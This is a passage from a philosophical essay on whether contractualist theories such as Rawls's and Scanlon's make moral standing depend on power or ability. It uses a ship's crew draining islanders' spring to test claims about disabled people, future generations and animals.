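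Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, rejects solutions that bring people into the contract with unequal status, and prefers to relax the conditions of entry. Christie Hartley's inclusive contractualism does this by broadening the idea of cooperation. According to *An Incomplete Inclusion of Non-Cooperators into a Rawlsian Theory of Justice*, she counts as cooperating citizens many disabled people whom a narrower definition would leave out. For example, a man who will never hold a job may contribute a great deal to his family's life.

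This works better for Rawls than the similar appeal to trust worked for Gauthier. A self-interested bargainer would ask whether the man's contribution was worth more than the support he received, whereas Rawls does not need to measure its value. But Rawls still requires some contribution, so anyone who contributes nothing under even the widest definition is excluded. *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, which summarises a book on severe intellectual disability and the social contract, finds the same pattern in other recent attempts to repair contract theory. Where these attempts secure a moral status for people with such disabilities, that status is derivative or contingent.

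### Unwilling and unable

Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, questions the link between reciprocity and production. Rawls often says that people will do their part in a just scheme only if others do theirs. Critics have taken this to mean that people who contribute nothing are entitled to none of the benefits. Lister instead thinks the condition is about recognition, because sharing fairly is a way for people to recognise one another as equals. Someone who could share but refuses denies others that recognition, while someone who is unable to contribute does not. On this reading, my duty to share depends on a reasonable assurance that those who *can* reciprocate will do so. A severely disabled person therefore has a claim on the benefits of cooperation like anyone else's.

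This is only partly successful as an interpretation of Rawls, because it does not explain why he left such people out of the original position. It does fit section 77, where he writes that "those who can give justice are owed justice", since people can give justice in return without producing anything. It is the strongest of the three as a repair, because it removes productivity as a condition of having a claim. It resembles Vanderschraaf's rule that people should contribute if they can, but egoists had no reason to adopt that rule, while people who want to live with others as equals do.

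Lister's condition could still be abused. He says that what rich countries owe poor ones in fair sharing depends on whether the poor ones would share fairly if they were the rich ones. A rich country can easily persuade itself that they wouldn't, and a poor one has no chance to prove otherwise. Lister limits this abuse by making only duties of fair sharing conditional. The duties not to kill or torture, and to save someone from starving or drowning when this takes little sacrifice, hold even toward people who would not do the same. So the crew could not excuse leaving the islanders to die of thirst by saying that the islanders might have done the same if they had the ship and guns.

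Lister would exclude only beings wholly incapable of a sense of justice. They cannot take part in mutual recognition, so in his view nobody owes them justice. He allows a possible exception for beings who once had the capacity or will develop it. People would still have duties of humanity toward those excluded, including a duty not to cause them pointless suffering, which would give them much the same protection as Hume gives powerless creatures. Unlike Hume, though, Lister would exclude nobody for being weak.

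## Scanlon's test of what can be justified to each person

Scanlon limits what counts as an objection instead of using Rawls's veil of ignorance. According to the formula in his 1998 book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it conflicts with any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". In other words, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it.

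The word "unforced" excludes threats, but the crew doesn't need to threaten the islanders. If Scanlon's formula protects them, it must be because of what he means by reasonable rejection.

### Principles and objections

Scanlon's principles are more flexible than rules such as "Don't steal". Everson (2007) explains in *A Unified Moral Terrain?* that they are general conclusions about which reasons justify which actions. One such principle would be that saving a day's sailing justifies taking water other people depend on. Somebody who rejects this principle can still accept that a crew dying of thirst may take more water.

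Scanlon assesses principles rather than single acts partly because people need assurance about how others will treat them. If every passing crew were free to drain the spring, the islanders would have reason to worry whenever a sail appeared, even if no crew ever drained it. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, borrows John Stuart Mill's word "security" for the justified confidence that others will leave certain parts of one's life alone. People can object to a principle for depriving them of this confidence, as well as for what particular acts do to them.

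Objections must rest on what Scanlon calls generic reasons, which people have because of their situation, whatever their tastes. People have such reasons to object to bodily injury, to being unable to rely on what others say and to losing control over their own bodies. A sailor who hates sailing more than most people do has no stronger objection to an extra day at sea, and an islander who has got used to thirst has no weaker objection to going without water. For a similar reason, Scanlon does not ask what people would actually accept. Jussi Suikkanen explains in *Contractualism* that some people are so modest that they would agree to being mistreated, and their agreement would not make it right. The same could be said of weak people who have learned to expect little.

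Scanlon also lets people object only on their own behalf. Gibbard (2003), in *Reasons to Reject Allowing*, shows why Scanlon needs this restriction. Without it, anyone appalled by bear-baiting could reject every code that allowed it, and bear-baiting would then violate what people owe to one another, although the bears are its victims. Gibbard agrees that there should be such a limit but cannot see how it follows from the rest of the theory.

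As Suikkanen reconstructs the test, one imagines everybody living under each possible principle and finds the person with the strongest objection to each. One then compares these objections in pairs. The principle that no one can reasonably reject is the one that faces the weakest of these objections.

| Principle | Strongest objection |
|---|---|
| Crews may empty the spring | Islanders go thirsty |
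| Crews may take what the islanders can spare | Sailors lose a day |
| Crews may take nothing | Sailors short of water may die before they reach port |

The second principle passes the test. An islander who rejected even that one would be unreasonable, because a sailor could die under the alternative. Scanlon uses "reasonable" roughly as people do when they call a belief reasonable, to mean that someone has sufficient reason for it given the relevant considerations. In this case, those considerations are the personal reasons of everyone the principle affects. Other people's reasons count because Scanlon stipulates that everyone is looking for principles that others could not reasonably reject either. Critics question whether he can judge what is sufficient without already relying on moral views, but even if he can't, the test differs sharply from a bargain.

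### Burdens instead of threats

Scanlon calls his form of justification interactive and contrasts it with the forms used by Gauthier and the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. For Gaus, a principle is justified only if every citizen has sufficient reason, by her own standards, to prefer it to having no principle at all. Other people's reasons bear on this only if she cares about them or if their likely actions affect her. The captain doesn't care about the islanders, and nothing they do will affect him, so he has no reason to prefer a principle that protects their water. On Scanlon's view, he must count their thirst whether or not he cares about it, and whether or not they could retaliate.

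The difference decides the case of Big and Little. Little would lose his life under a principle that allowed the killing, while Big would lose one of his three days under a principle that required cooperation. Little's objection is plainly stronger, so Big would wrong him by killing him. If Little acquired a gun, Big would have a new reason to make peace on Gauthier's view, but Little's objection would stay the same, because being killed is as bad for an armed man as for an unarmed one. If Little became useless as a partner, Big would lose two days instead of one by leaving him alone. Big's objection would then be somewhat stronger, but still much weaker than Little's.

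Under Scanlon's test, a strong party can't defeat a principle by threatening the people who adopt it. Suppose Big announces that he will burn down the village if people adopt a principle against killing. The villagers would then seem to have a reason to reject that principle, since they would lose their homes. But the test compares the lives people would lead if everyone accepted a principle, and if Big accepted this one, he wouldn't punish people for adopting it. The villagers can also reject a principle that allows anyone to burn down homes to get his way. They may still have to give in to Big, but that would not make his terms just.

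### One objector against many

Hobbes thought weak people could make themselves dangerous by joining forces. In the 1998 version of Scanlon's theory, numbers hardly matter, because each person's objection is weighed separately. In one of his examples, equipment has fallen on Jones in a television transmitter room and is giving him agonising electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would each lose a little pleasure, but no single viewer's objection is as strong as Jones's, so the station must stop the broadcast.

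The same reasoning gives a worse answer when the harms are closer in size. As Suikkanen points out in a shorter essay, it seems to require a rescuer to save one person from death instead of saving millions from paralysis. Scanlon tried to avoid this by grouping nearly equal harms together and using the number of people affected to break ties. In his 2025 paper he goes further and gives up strictly comparing objections one against one, because doing so leaves out most people's reasons.

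His new argument still starts from individuals. Suppose the tide is rising around two rocks, with four people on one and three on the other, and a boat can reach only one rock in time. One of the four wants to reject a principle that would let the rescuer save the three. The three have opposing reasons, but rejecting the principle would also save her three companions, whose reasons balance theirs. Nothing then outweighs her own reason, so she can reasonably reject the principle. The same goes for each of the others on her rock, so the rescuer would wrong all four by saving the three.

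Scanlon accepts an odd asymmetry. Many smaller reasons can together make it unreasonable for someone to reject a principle, but they can't together be a ground for rejecting one, because they don't belong to any single person. He also excludes some reasons, and doubts that we need to consider a stranger's momentary enjoyment when someone else is in great pain, so Jones remains safe. But a lone person is less secure than she was in the 1998 theory, since enough people with serious losses might now defeat her objection. They would defeat it because each of them has something important at stake, whether or not they could overpower her.

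It also matters when one measures an objection. Suppose a health service performs painful, dangerous experiments on a few people chosen at random, to everyone else's benefit. With Suikkanen's figures, each person has a 99.9 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 1,000:

0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 98.9

Everybody might welcome the policy in advance, but its victims have an overwhelming objection afterwards, which is why Scanlon originally looked at how people's lives turn out. He and most other contractualists now give at least some weight to people's prospects in advance, because otherwise they would have to forbid every useful activity that occasionally kills someone, such as driving. The fairness of the lottery therefore matters. If the service always chose prisoners or orphans because nobody would defend them, those people would face much worse odds and could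 reject the policy before it began.

### Why the captain should care

None of this explains why the captain should care about the result. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) describes a dilemma in answering such questions. It is circular to tell the captain that he should act rightly because acting otherwise is wrong, but telling him that honesty will benefit him is more like offering a bribe.

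Scanlon's own answer is that we have reason to want to live with others on terms we can justify to them, a relation he calls mutual recognition. Suikkanen explains its appeal partly by arguing that someone who acts on a principle others could reasonably reject shows that he is willing to overlook their serious objections and does not treat them as equals. Someone who respects their objections can stand by what he has done.

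People who live in this way will probably trust one another and cooperate, which is useful to them. A contractarian might suspect that this usefulness is the real attraction, but a man who wants only to be trusted needs only to *seem* trustworthy, and only to people whose help he may need. Suppose the captain drains the spring at night and convinces the islanders that it dried up by itself. They may go on trusting him, so he loses nothing strategically, but he has made mutual recognition between them impossible, because he could not tell them the truth and also defend what he did.

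On Scanlon's view, the captain has the duty even if he doesn't want such a relation, because the claim is about what he has reason to want. On Gauthier's theory, reasons depend on a person's own preferences, so indifference together with superior power may well release him. Scanlon's view has this advantage, but it leaves him with less to say to a ruthless man. He finds Kant's attempt to derive morality from rational agency unconvincing and does not see how to go deeper than claims about reasons, which he calls "the bedrock (or perhaps I should say the shifting sand)". A Hobbesian can therefore deny that the captain has any such reason without making a logical mistake.

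The captain can also have reason to seek mutual recognition with islanders who will never know what he did, though the word "mutual" may seem strange here. He would have little reason to seek it if the relation were valuable only because others recognised him in return. But on Scanlon's description, what matters is having an honest answer to give if somebody complains, and the captain can have one even if the islanders never get the chance to complain. If they had to have that chance, contractualists would have nothing to say about people we can never meet.

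### People who come later

Future generations are the clearest test of whether a theory makes duties depend on power. We can poison the land of people born in three hundred years and use up what they will need, but they can do nothing to us, whereas the islanders might conceivably find a weapon or a rescuer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that the lack of direct reciprocity between people who are not contemporaries can make it seem that justice does not apply between them.

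Suppose a town can store its nuclear waste in cheap containers that will leak after three hundred years, or pay a little more for containers that will last until the waste is harmless. Under a theory of mutual advantage, the townspeople owe the eventual victims nothing. A contractarian could reply that an unbroken chain of bargains may link the generations, since parents need their children's help in old age, those children will need their own children's help, and so on. But the waste harms nobody in the first three hundred years, and every generation in that time gains from the cheap containers or loses nothing by them, so none has a self-interested reason to insist on better ones. The townspeople might protect their descendants out of love, but people who love their grandchildren rarely feel the same love for strangers ten generations away.

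Scanlon can ask whether those strangers could reasonably reject a principle that lets people save a little money by exposing others to radiation. They clearly could, because anyone has reason to want to avoid radiation sickness. This is a generic reason, so nobody needs to know the strangers' names or tastes. The strangers don't have to exist yet either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the test depends on possible objections and not on actual bargaining. Rawls had to add an assumption that the parties care about their descendants, but Scanlon can treat later people like anyone else an action affects.

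Future people raise a further difficulty because our choices also influence who will exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined cases like Mary's, who can have a child in winter or in summer. Because of a rare condition, a child she has in winter will have serious ailments, though its life will still be worth living. A summer child would be healthy, but a different child. Mary chooses winter to avoid a slight inconvenience. Most people think she acts wrongly, yet it is hard to say who could object, because the winter child would otherwise never have existed and the summer child never does. The same difficulty arises for the town if its choice of containers affects who meets whom, and therefore who is alive when the waste leaks.

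Whether someone has a complaint here doesn't depend on power. Suppose the winter child grows up to be a dictator with complete power over his mother. He still can't complain that a summer birth would have been better for him. Suppose instead that a hiker buries a broken bottle that cuts a girl's foot a century later, and that burying it didn't affect who was born. The girl never had any power over the hiker, but she has an ordinary objection to what he did.

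Contractualists have proposed two main responses to Mary's case. One is that she shows too little respect for her future child, whoever it turns out to be, but they would then have to explain how the winter child can make this complaint for himself. Parfit suggested a second, that people could also reject principles for impartial reasons, such as a concern that whoever lives in the future should live well. That would explain why Mary acts wrongly, but it would abandon Scanlon's rule that people object only on their own behalf and move his theory closer to consequentialism, which judges acts or rules by how good their results are.

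### When the strong have more to lose

Strength can affect what people stand to lose, so it might indirectly affect the result of the test. Suppose, as before, that killing Little were worth five days to Big. Big would then lose three days under a principle that required cooperation, whereas Little would lose only the two days he would have had under a principle that allowed the killing. If the weight of an objection depended only on the number of days at stake, Big could reasonably reject the principle that protects Little.

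Gibbard describes a more realistic case, which he calls "a classic bargaining situation in moral guise". Settlers divide new land fairly for ranching, then discover oil under some of the ranches. The ranchers with oil say it goes with the land, while the others want equal shares. Suppose there are ten ranchers and all the oil, worth $10 million, lies under one ranch. Equal sharing would cost its owner $9 million, while letting her keep it all would cost each of the others $1 million. A simple comparison of individual losses therefore favours the person who stands to gain most, much as Gauthier's bargain lets the party with the most to gain make the largest claim.

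Scanlon answers that the strength of a reason does not always depend on the size of the gain or loss. He is inclined to agree with Parfit that it may also depend on how badly off the person would otherwise be. Big would still have two days after losing three, but Little would have none. The lucky rancher would end up with $1 million under equal sharing, the same as everyone else. Little can also appeal to security, because no weaker person would be safe under a principle that let others kill him whenever they gained enough by it. Big may be too strong to need this security himself, but on an interactive test he must still take Little's need for it into account.

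This settles Big's case more clearly than the ranchers'. The lucky rancher can reply that she also needs security and that people could not plan their lives if others could reopen a fair settlement whenever someone got lucky. Gibbard doubts that we can use the idea of reasonable rejection to settle the dispute without first deciding who is entitled to the oil. He also points out that if being reasonable meant only acting on one's own reasons and a wish to reach agreement, the test would look much like standard bargaining theory. A rancher rich enough to wait for years would then have less reason to compromise. Scanlon can exclude that advantage. He thinks morality rests on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles, and he now regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement. His test may leave the division of the oil uncertain,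 but the rancher's ability to hold out does not increase her share.

Strength more often adds to a person's duties. A strong swimmer who passes a drowning child can rescue her with little risk, while a weak swimmer might drown too, so only the strong one has to dive in. Elizabeth Ashford argues that comparing objections in this way leads to an extremely demanding duty to help people in need. Parfit thought Scanlon's theory even required a person to give up an organ and lose a few years of life if the organ would give someone else many more.

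Scanlon replies that under such a principle White could keep the organ only until someone else needed it more. Everyone is both a possible donor and a possible recipient, and each person may reasonably prefer secure possession of her own organs to a claim on other people's. But when one party always gives and the other always receives, they can't both settle the matter by asking which arrangement they would choose for themselves. The crew will never need water from the islanders again, and we will never need anything from people born in three hundred years. In such cases contractualists have to weigh one person's reasons directly against another's, and Scanlon admits that these judgments are often unclear. A powerful party could exploit this uncertainty by exaggerating its own burdens, but it would still have to point to a burden, because its ability to ignore the other side is not a reason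 for rejecting a principle.

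## Whether being owed a justification depends on an ability

Under Scanlon's test, power doesn't strengthen anyone's objection, but the test helps only those whose objections count. Suppose the forty adults on the island live with a newborn baby, a man with a cognitive disability so severe that he will never understand a reason, and a dog. All three will suffer from thirst if the crew empties the spring, but none of them can understand or criticize the captain's excuses. If the captain owes a justification only to beings who can do that, Scanlon has made standing depend on an ability, and he may have excluded many of the same beings that Gauthier does.

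### From a point of view to a capacity for reasons

Scanlon's first, generous answer, in *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982), was that morality applies to a being if the idea of justifying something to a being of that kind makes sense. He thought this required at least three things. The being must have a good, so that things can go better or worse for it. Its good must be enough like ours for comparison, because reasonable rejection depends on weighing one party's burdens against another's. It must also have a point of view, meaning there is something it is like to be that being.

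The being does not have to agree to anything itself, because a trustee can accept or reject principles on its behalf. But someone could also act as trustee for a tomato plant, a forest or an ant colony, and Scanlon doesn't think morality covers these. A tomato plant can do well or badly, but there is nobody to receive a justification. A creature that feels pain seems to meet all three conditions, because it has a point of view, pain makes it worse off, and its pain is comparable to ours. The baby, the man and the dog therefore all meet the conditions.

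Scanlon left open in 1982 whether these conditions were sufficient. Some philosophers would add that the being must be able to agree to things or understand moral argument, or that we must be able, at least in principle, to communicate the justification to it. He was much firmer about two other proposals, which would restrict morality to beings that can observe its constraints or to beings that can give others something in return. He found it "extremely implausible" that beings without these capacities fall entirely outside morality's protection, because we can still make sense of justifying ourselves to them. At most, lacking these capacities changes what a being owes and what others owe it. For example, a man who can't carry water has no duty to carry any, but it doesn't follow that others may drink his share.

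By 1998 Scanlon had become more restrictive. In *What We Owe to Each Other* he considers five classes of beings, each contained in the one before. The first includes everything that has a good. The second includes beings that are conscious and can feel pain. The third includes those that can judge things to be better or worse and can hold what he calls judgment-sensitive attitudes. The fourth includes those that can make the particular judgments involved in moral reasoning, and the fifth includes only those with whom it is to our advantage to enter into a system of mutual restraint. Scanlon builds his account around the third class.

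An attitude is judgment-sensitive if it responds to its holder's view of the reasons for it. Elmore (2021), in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, explains that it makes sense to ask for or offer reasons that justify such attitudes, which include beliefs, intentions, hopes and fears. A sailor who fears a snake in the hold should stop being afraid when he sees that it is a coil of rope. His thirst is not judgment-sensitive, because no argument could show him that it was a mistake. Elmore takes Scanlon to require an ability to reflect on one's reasons. A dog may have a reason to avoid a man who has kicked it, but it can't ask itself whether the reason is a good one.

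The adults on the island belong to the first four classes but not to the fifth, since the crew gains nothing from restraint toward them. Scanlon's grounds for rejecting the fifth class follow from his view of why people should care about morality. In a note to his recent paper on intuitionism, he observes that how far morality extends depends on the reason for caring about it. If people accept moral standards for the sake of what others will do in return, they naturally apply those standards only to people whose restraint is worth having. But a captain who wants to be able to justify himself has no reason to set this limit, because people who cannot benefit him are just as able to ask for a justification.

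Scanlon's claims for his theory also became more modest between the two works. In 1982 he offered it as an account of morality, but he recalls in *Morality and Responsibility* that he later recognised moral faults it didn't explain, such as failing to develop one's talents or to care about one's children. In the 1998 book he therefore claims to describe only the part of morality that concerns what people owe to each other. This makes excluding the dog less drastic. A being outside the contract would have been outside morality altogether on the 1982 account, but after 1998 hurting the dog could still be wrong, even though the captain could not *wrong* the dog.

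### Is this power under another name?

The two theories have different entrance requirements, as a few cases will show, but they leave out many of the same beings. Gauthier's bargain leaves out animals and people who can't contribute anything, and Scanlon's third class leaves out the baby, the man and the dog. A sceptic could object that, in both theories, capable adults seem to have set a requirement that capable adults meet.

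| Being | Can help or harm the crew | Has a point of view | Can assess reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult islander | No | Yes | Yes |
| Newborn baby | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Man with a severe cognitive disability | No | Yes | No |
| Islanders' dog | No | Yes | No |
| Ship's cat that kills the rats | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tomato plant | No | No | No |

Gauthier requires both power and the ability to reason, so none of these beings qualifies as a party to a bargain with the crew. Scanlon's 1998 criterion admits the adult islander, and the conditions he gave in 1982 would admit every being in the table except the tomato plant. The cat has some power over the crew, but that power doesn't affect its standing under either of Scanlon's accounts.

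Power also matters by degrees, since a more useful bargainer can often expect more. Scanlon's capacity instead works as a threshold, much as moral personality does for Rawls. Greater ability gives people some more objections. An adult can object if someone manipulates her or treats her illness without asking, whereas few people think an owner wrongs a dog by hiding heartworm medicine in its food. But these objections are to particular kinds of treatment and don't make the adult's pain count for more than the dog's.

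Someone's ability to assess reasons doesn't depend on how strong the other party is. The 1982 comparability condition, however, does depend on a relation between the parties, because it requires the being's good to be sufficiently similar to *ours*. If a creature's good were so strange that we had no idea how to weigh its losses against our own, it would fail the condition partly because of what we are like. But similarity holds in both directions, so if its good is not comparable to ours, ours is not comparable to its good, and neither side owes the other a justification. The stronger side would probably benefit more from this in practice, but not because its strength had given it a status that the other lacked.

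A party to Gauthier's bargain must have something to contribute or withhold, whereas Scanlon requires only that she be the kind of being to whom one can give reasons. On Scanlon's view, an islander who is asleep or gagged keeps her objection, although she can't press it and the crew has nothing to hope or fear from her.

Scanlon's account of moral motivation gives the sceptic a better argument. Scanlon explains the importance of justification by the value of mutual recognition, which seems to require two parties who can each give and receive reasons. This requirement looks like a demand for something in return, with reasons in place of goods. It connects Scanlon with theories of reciprocity, but it doesn't bring back the power condition, because a person can meet it without having anything the other party wants.

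But it also creates a difficulty for Scanlon. If the captain has reason to want an honest answer for islanders who will never ask for one, it is not obvious why the being the answer concerns must be able to understand it. Scanlon can reply that the islanders, unlike a dog, could have asked, and that the captain relates to them as people who might. This explains why the captain's relation to the islanders is special, but not yet why only beings who could ask can be wronged.

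### Those born to human parents

Scanlon includes both the baby and the man. Babies will normally develop judgment-sensitive attitudes, and he denies that they are "separate kinds of creatures" from the adults they will become. If the crew damages the baby's health for the sake of convenience, it harms someone who may later ask for a justification.

The case is harder if the baby has an illness that will kill it within a year. Nobody will ever be able to justify anything to it, so its own future can't explain why it is owed a justification. Scanlon's remark about normal development would still apply, but as a claim about what is normal for babies rather than about what will happen to this one.

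Scanlon needs a similar argument for the man who will never understand a reason. As Elmore reports, Scanlon thinks that the man's birth to human parents gives us a strong reason to count him among those owed a justification. A trustee can then reject principles that the man would have had grounds to reject if he could reason. Unlike the secondary standing that some contractarians offer, this standing doesn't depend on having influential friends, because an orphan was born to human parents just as the navigator's son was.

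But this makes the man's standing depend on his relation to other people, although he has as much reason as anyone else to avoid thirst, despite his disability. Elmore agrees with the philosopher Matthew Talbert that Scanlon can't escape the charge of speciesism, a prejudice in favour of one's own species, if being biologically human is enough for standing, whatever a person's present or future abilities. The man would then have standing that the dog lacks, even though the dog might understand more than he does.

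The appeal to birth also leaves it unclear who has reason to recognise the man. Suppose that rational travellers from another planet come to drain the spring. They would owe the adult islanders a justification, because the adults can assess reasons. But the man was not born to any of the travellers, so if he is owed a justification because he is one of *us*, they could take his water without wronging him. Scanlon could say that everyone has reason to recognise the children of any beings who are owed justifications. That would protect the man, but Scanlon would then have to explain why the man's parentage should matter to members of another species.

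### The appeal to kinds

Other philosophers have tried to base such people's moral standing on the kind of being they are. Carl Cohen (not the Cohen who defends secondary standing) argues that human beings belong to a kind that characteristically lives a moral life, and that the capacity for moral judgment shouldn't be tested person by person. On his view, disabled people keep the status that comes with belonging to that kind, which rats never had. Bauer and Svolba, in *Justice at the Margins*, call this the argument from kinds.

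A New York appeal court used similar reasoning in 2014, when campaigners asked it to recognise a captive chimpanzee's right to freedom from unlawful detention. The court refused because chimpanzees cannot bear legal responsibilities. It acknowledged that some humans are less able to bear them than others, but said that human beings have this ability "collectively".

The usual objection is that assigning status to kinds and not to individuals seems arbitrary. People don't normally reason this way about abilities. A captain would not post a blind man as lookout just because human beings can characteristically see. Bauer and Svolba think that without an explanation of what makes moral status different, the argument amounts to a prejudice in favour of our own species.

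They think the best explanation appeals to misfortune. A severely disabled person and a healthy mouse may both be unable to reason, but we think only the person has suffered a misfortune. Nothing in human nature prevents her from reasoning, so things could have gone differently for her, whereas a mouse could not have been anything else. One might then hold that those who lack reason through misfortune should have the same rights as those who have it.

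Bauer and Svolba reply that this only moves the arbitrariness back a step. The fact that a person might have been able to reason does not make a painful experiment hurt her more than it would hurt an animal with similar capacities. Nor is it clear why her misfortune should give her a moral status she would otherwise lack. A defender might say that it is wrong to exploit someone's misfortune by using her in ways that morality would have forbidden had she not suffered it. Bauer and Svolba imagine a researcher who agrees that it is a tragedy for some people to lack reason but proposes to get some good out of it by testing drugs on them. They argue that if the proposal appals us, it is because we already believe these people have rights. Their misfortune doesn't explain those rights, since the researcher admits that they have suffered it.

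This seems right, and it also weakens Scanlon's appeal to normal development, at least for a baby who will never develop. The baby and the man may still have standing, but if so, the abilities of other human beings are a poor explanation of it.

Bauer and Svolba return to Rawls's veil of ignorance for a different explanation. They argue that self-interested people behind the veil would extend rights to anyone in whom they could recognise themselves. People can do this by imagining another person's life, as we might imagine being a pharaoh worrying about the Nile floods. They can also do it by thinking that they might have been that person if things had gone differently, as a pharaoh might think about a slave. The contractors can recognise themselves in the disabled man in this second way, without having to imagine what his life is like. Bauer and Svolba think we can't recognise ourselves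 in cats as we can in pharaohs and slaves.

Their proposal gives the contractors a reason to protect the man that is unrelated to his usefulness. But it makes his protection depend on what they can imagine. If his disability is due to a chromosome he has had since conception, a contractor might doubt that she could ever have been him, even if she can easily imagine becoming disabled in an accident. And if she can imagine being him, it is hard to see why she could not also imagine being an ape.

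### A trustee for the dog

Peter Carruthers claimed that contractualism could give every human being full moral standing and withhold it from animals without being arbitrary. Boonin-Vail quotes and examines this claim in *Contractarianism Gone Wild*. If the appeal to kinds fails, it is hard to defend giving the man full standing while withholding it from the dog, because the dog's abilities are no worse than the man's.

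Scanlon thinks there are limits on how the captain may treat the dog. Parfit quotes him as saying that we have reason to prevent and relieve animals' pain, and that failing to respond to this reason "is a moral fault". But for Scanlon the reason is impersonal, because it comes from the badness of pain and not from any claim the dog has on the captain. Elmore objects that this puts animals in the same general category as the Grand Canyon, even if they rank higher within it.

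The classification has practical consequences. A sailor who wants to respect animals can reject a principle that would require her to ignore their suffering, because it would stop her from living as she thinks she should. But according to Elmore, Scanlon doesn't let her reject a principle merely because it *permits* people to ignore that suffering. Her objection protects her freedom of conscience, and animals benefit only if she happens to care about them. Suikkanen considers a principle that would let someone boil a dog alive because he felt like it. Dog lovers could object that knowing about it would distress them, but most of us think the dog matters in its own right.

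Scanlon grants that torturing an animal can seem to be something for which we should feel guilty *to the animal itself*, and that a contractualist could respond by giving animals trustees. But he doesn't adopt the idea. Elmore finds two reasons for this in Scanlon's book. An animal's trustee would object only to pain, so the result would hardly differ from saying that pain is bad. Scanlon also thinks that human beings, including babies and severely disabled people, have a significantly different moral status from animals.

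The results might differ more than the first of these reasons suggests. Suppose 5,000 spectators each get an hour's amusement from a bear-baiting. A trustee for the bear could compare its agony with one spectator's amusement at a time, as Scanlon does for Jones and the football viewers, and no spectator has an objection nearly as strong. If the bear's pain is only an impersonal evil, nobody can make that objection. One must then weigh the pain against the entertainment in some other way, and Scanlon's rule against adding up small pleasures doesn't automatically apply. The trustee also helps with Gibbard's problem about bystanders. Someone who is merely appalled can't reject the practice on her own behalf, but the trustee appeals to the bear's suffering.

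But a trustee can't give the bear its standing, because a tomato plant could have a trustee too. A contractualist must decide that the bear is owed a justification before asking what its trustee would say, and must base that decision on something else, such as the fact that the bear has a point of view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes a more basic objection from utilitarians. The most plausible reason not to torture an animal, they argue, is that it suffers, and a theory that appeals to what one could justify to a trustee accounts for this reason only indirectly. Colin McGinn, whom Suikkanen quotes, similarly holds that causing infants pain "for no good reason" is wrong because pain is bad, not because infants could reasonably object.

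A contractualist can answer part of this. Vaccinating a baby or giving a dog an injection hurts it, but a sensible trustee would accept both. McGinn's own phrase implies that some reasons for causing pain are good, and the contractualist test is useful because comparing objections is a way to find out which. A utilitarian can also compare reasons, but her method might permit the bear-baiting if the crowd were large enough.

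The answer does not address the other part of the complaint. A captain who has let the dog go thirsty ought to be sorry about its thirst, and it seems odd to tell him that he should be sorry because an imaginary representative had a good case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that contractualists can reply by limiting what they claim to explain. They can say that they are concerned only with the sense of wrongness that matters when people hold one another accountable, and that our obligations to animals are different because we cannot meaningfully justify ourselves to them. This may be a good reason to leave animals to another part of morality, but it would also apply to the disabled man, since we cannot meaningfully justify ourselves to him either.

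### Including every being with a point of view

Talbert thinks that contractualists should include animals and can do so without changing much in Scanlon's theory. As Elmore explains the argument, Scanlon already treats ordinary adults as if they were their own trustees. Even if an islander is too modest to complain, he credits her with the objection she would make if she thought about it well. Talbert argues that since her standing doesn't depend on her actual reasoning, it is arbitrary to insist that a dog be able to reason before we consider its interests.

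Scanlon could answer that someone might explain the objection to the islander, who could then make it her own, whereas nobody could do that for the dog. This is a good reason to say that the captain has a fuller moral relationship with the islander. But the difference separates her from the disabled man as well as from the dog, so Scanlon needs an independent way of including the man before he can use it to exclude the dog.

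One could also imagine that every creature with experiences has a perfectly reasonable counterpart, which shares its burdens and can judge principles on its behalf. The captain would then ask whether the dog's counterpart could reject a principle that lets crews empty springs. It is hard to say how closely the counterpart should resemble the dog. A dog that could reason would probably resent its collar and demand a say in where it lived. Letting the counterpart raise those complaints would give dogs objections to things that don't trouble them. It is more sensible to let the counterpart speak only for the interests the dog really has, in which case it does the same job as a trustee. This restriction gives up nothing that a defender of animals should want.

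Suikkanen describes a way to do without a trustee, on which a being might have a reason to reject a principle even if it can't reject anything. The dog's thirst would then be the dog's own reason, which fits better than a trustee does with Scanlon's rule that objections must be made on one's own behalf. But this relies on a less familiar idea of a reason. A man asleep in a burning house has a reason to leave that he doesn't know about, but he would recognise it if he woke up, whereas the dog could never recognise a reason to reject a principle.

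Elmore doubts that we need contractualism for these cases. Dogs beg to go out, comfort their owners and come to rely on them, and an owner who ignores all this for no good reason fails the dog, whatever a trustee might say. Elmore makes the same point about a man whose mentally disabled son gestures for a sandwich. The main reasons not to hit or ignore the boy concern his relationship with his father and his capacity for such relationships, and few fathers would think first about what is normal for the human species.

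Elmore extends this to animals that could have such relationships but don't, since it would be arbitrary to owe something to dogs but nothing to pigs, which are at least as intelligent. Scanlon says that a friend who would steal a stranger's kidney for you doesn't respect you as a person, because he would treat you just as badly if he stopped liking you. Elmore suggests that people who love their dogs but eat pigs treat their dogs much as this friend treats you.

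Elmore uses what Scanlon calls the remorse test as evidence that we owe animals something. When we have wronged someone, we feel a particular kind of remorse because she has an objection we can't answer. Elmore reports feeling this after shouting at a dog, and attributes other people's lack of such feelings to a cultural bias in favour of humans. A critic could just as easily explain Elmore's remorse as sentimentality, so the test will not persuade anyone who doesn't already share the feeling.

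The capacity for relationships is also an ability, so Elmore's proposal might exclude a solitary animal that never bonds with anyone. Elmore softens the proposal by allowing that we have obligations to a parent with Alzheimer's disease who no longer recognises us, and that the capacity to suffer might be enough by itself to create duties. The second concession matters more, because if the capacity to suffer is enough, relationships are not needed to explain why a stray dog can be wronged, though they can still explain why an owner owes more to her own dog than to the stray.

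On Elmore's view, contractualism keeps a smaller role. It explains why nobody may drug or sterilise a competent adult for her own good, and it governs how we bring up children, who will one day be able to object to what we taught them. But it would no longer be the main explanation of why we must not hurt a baby.

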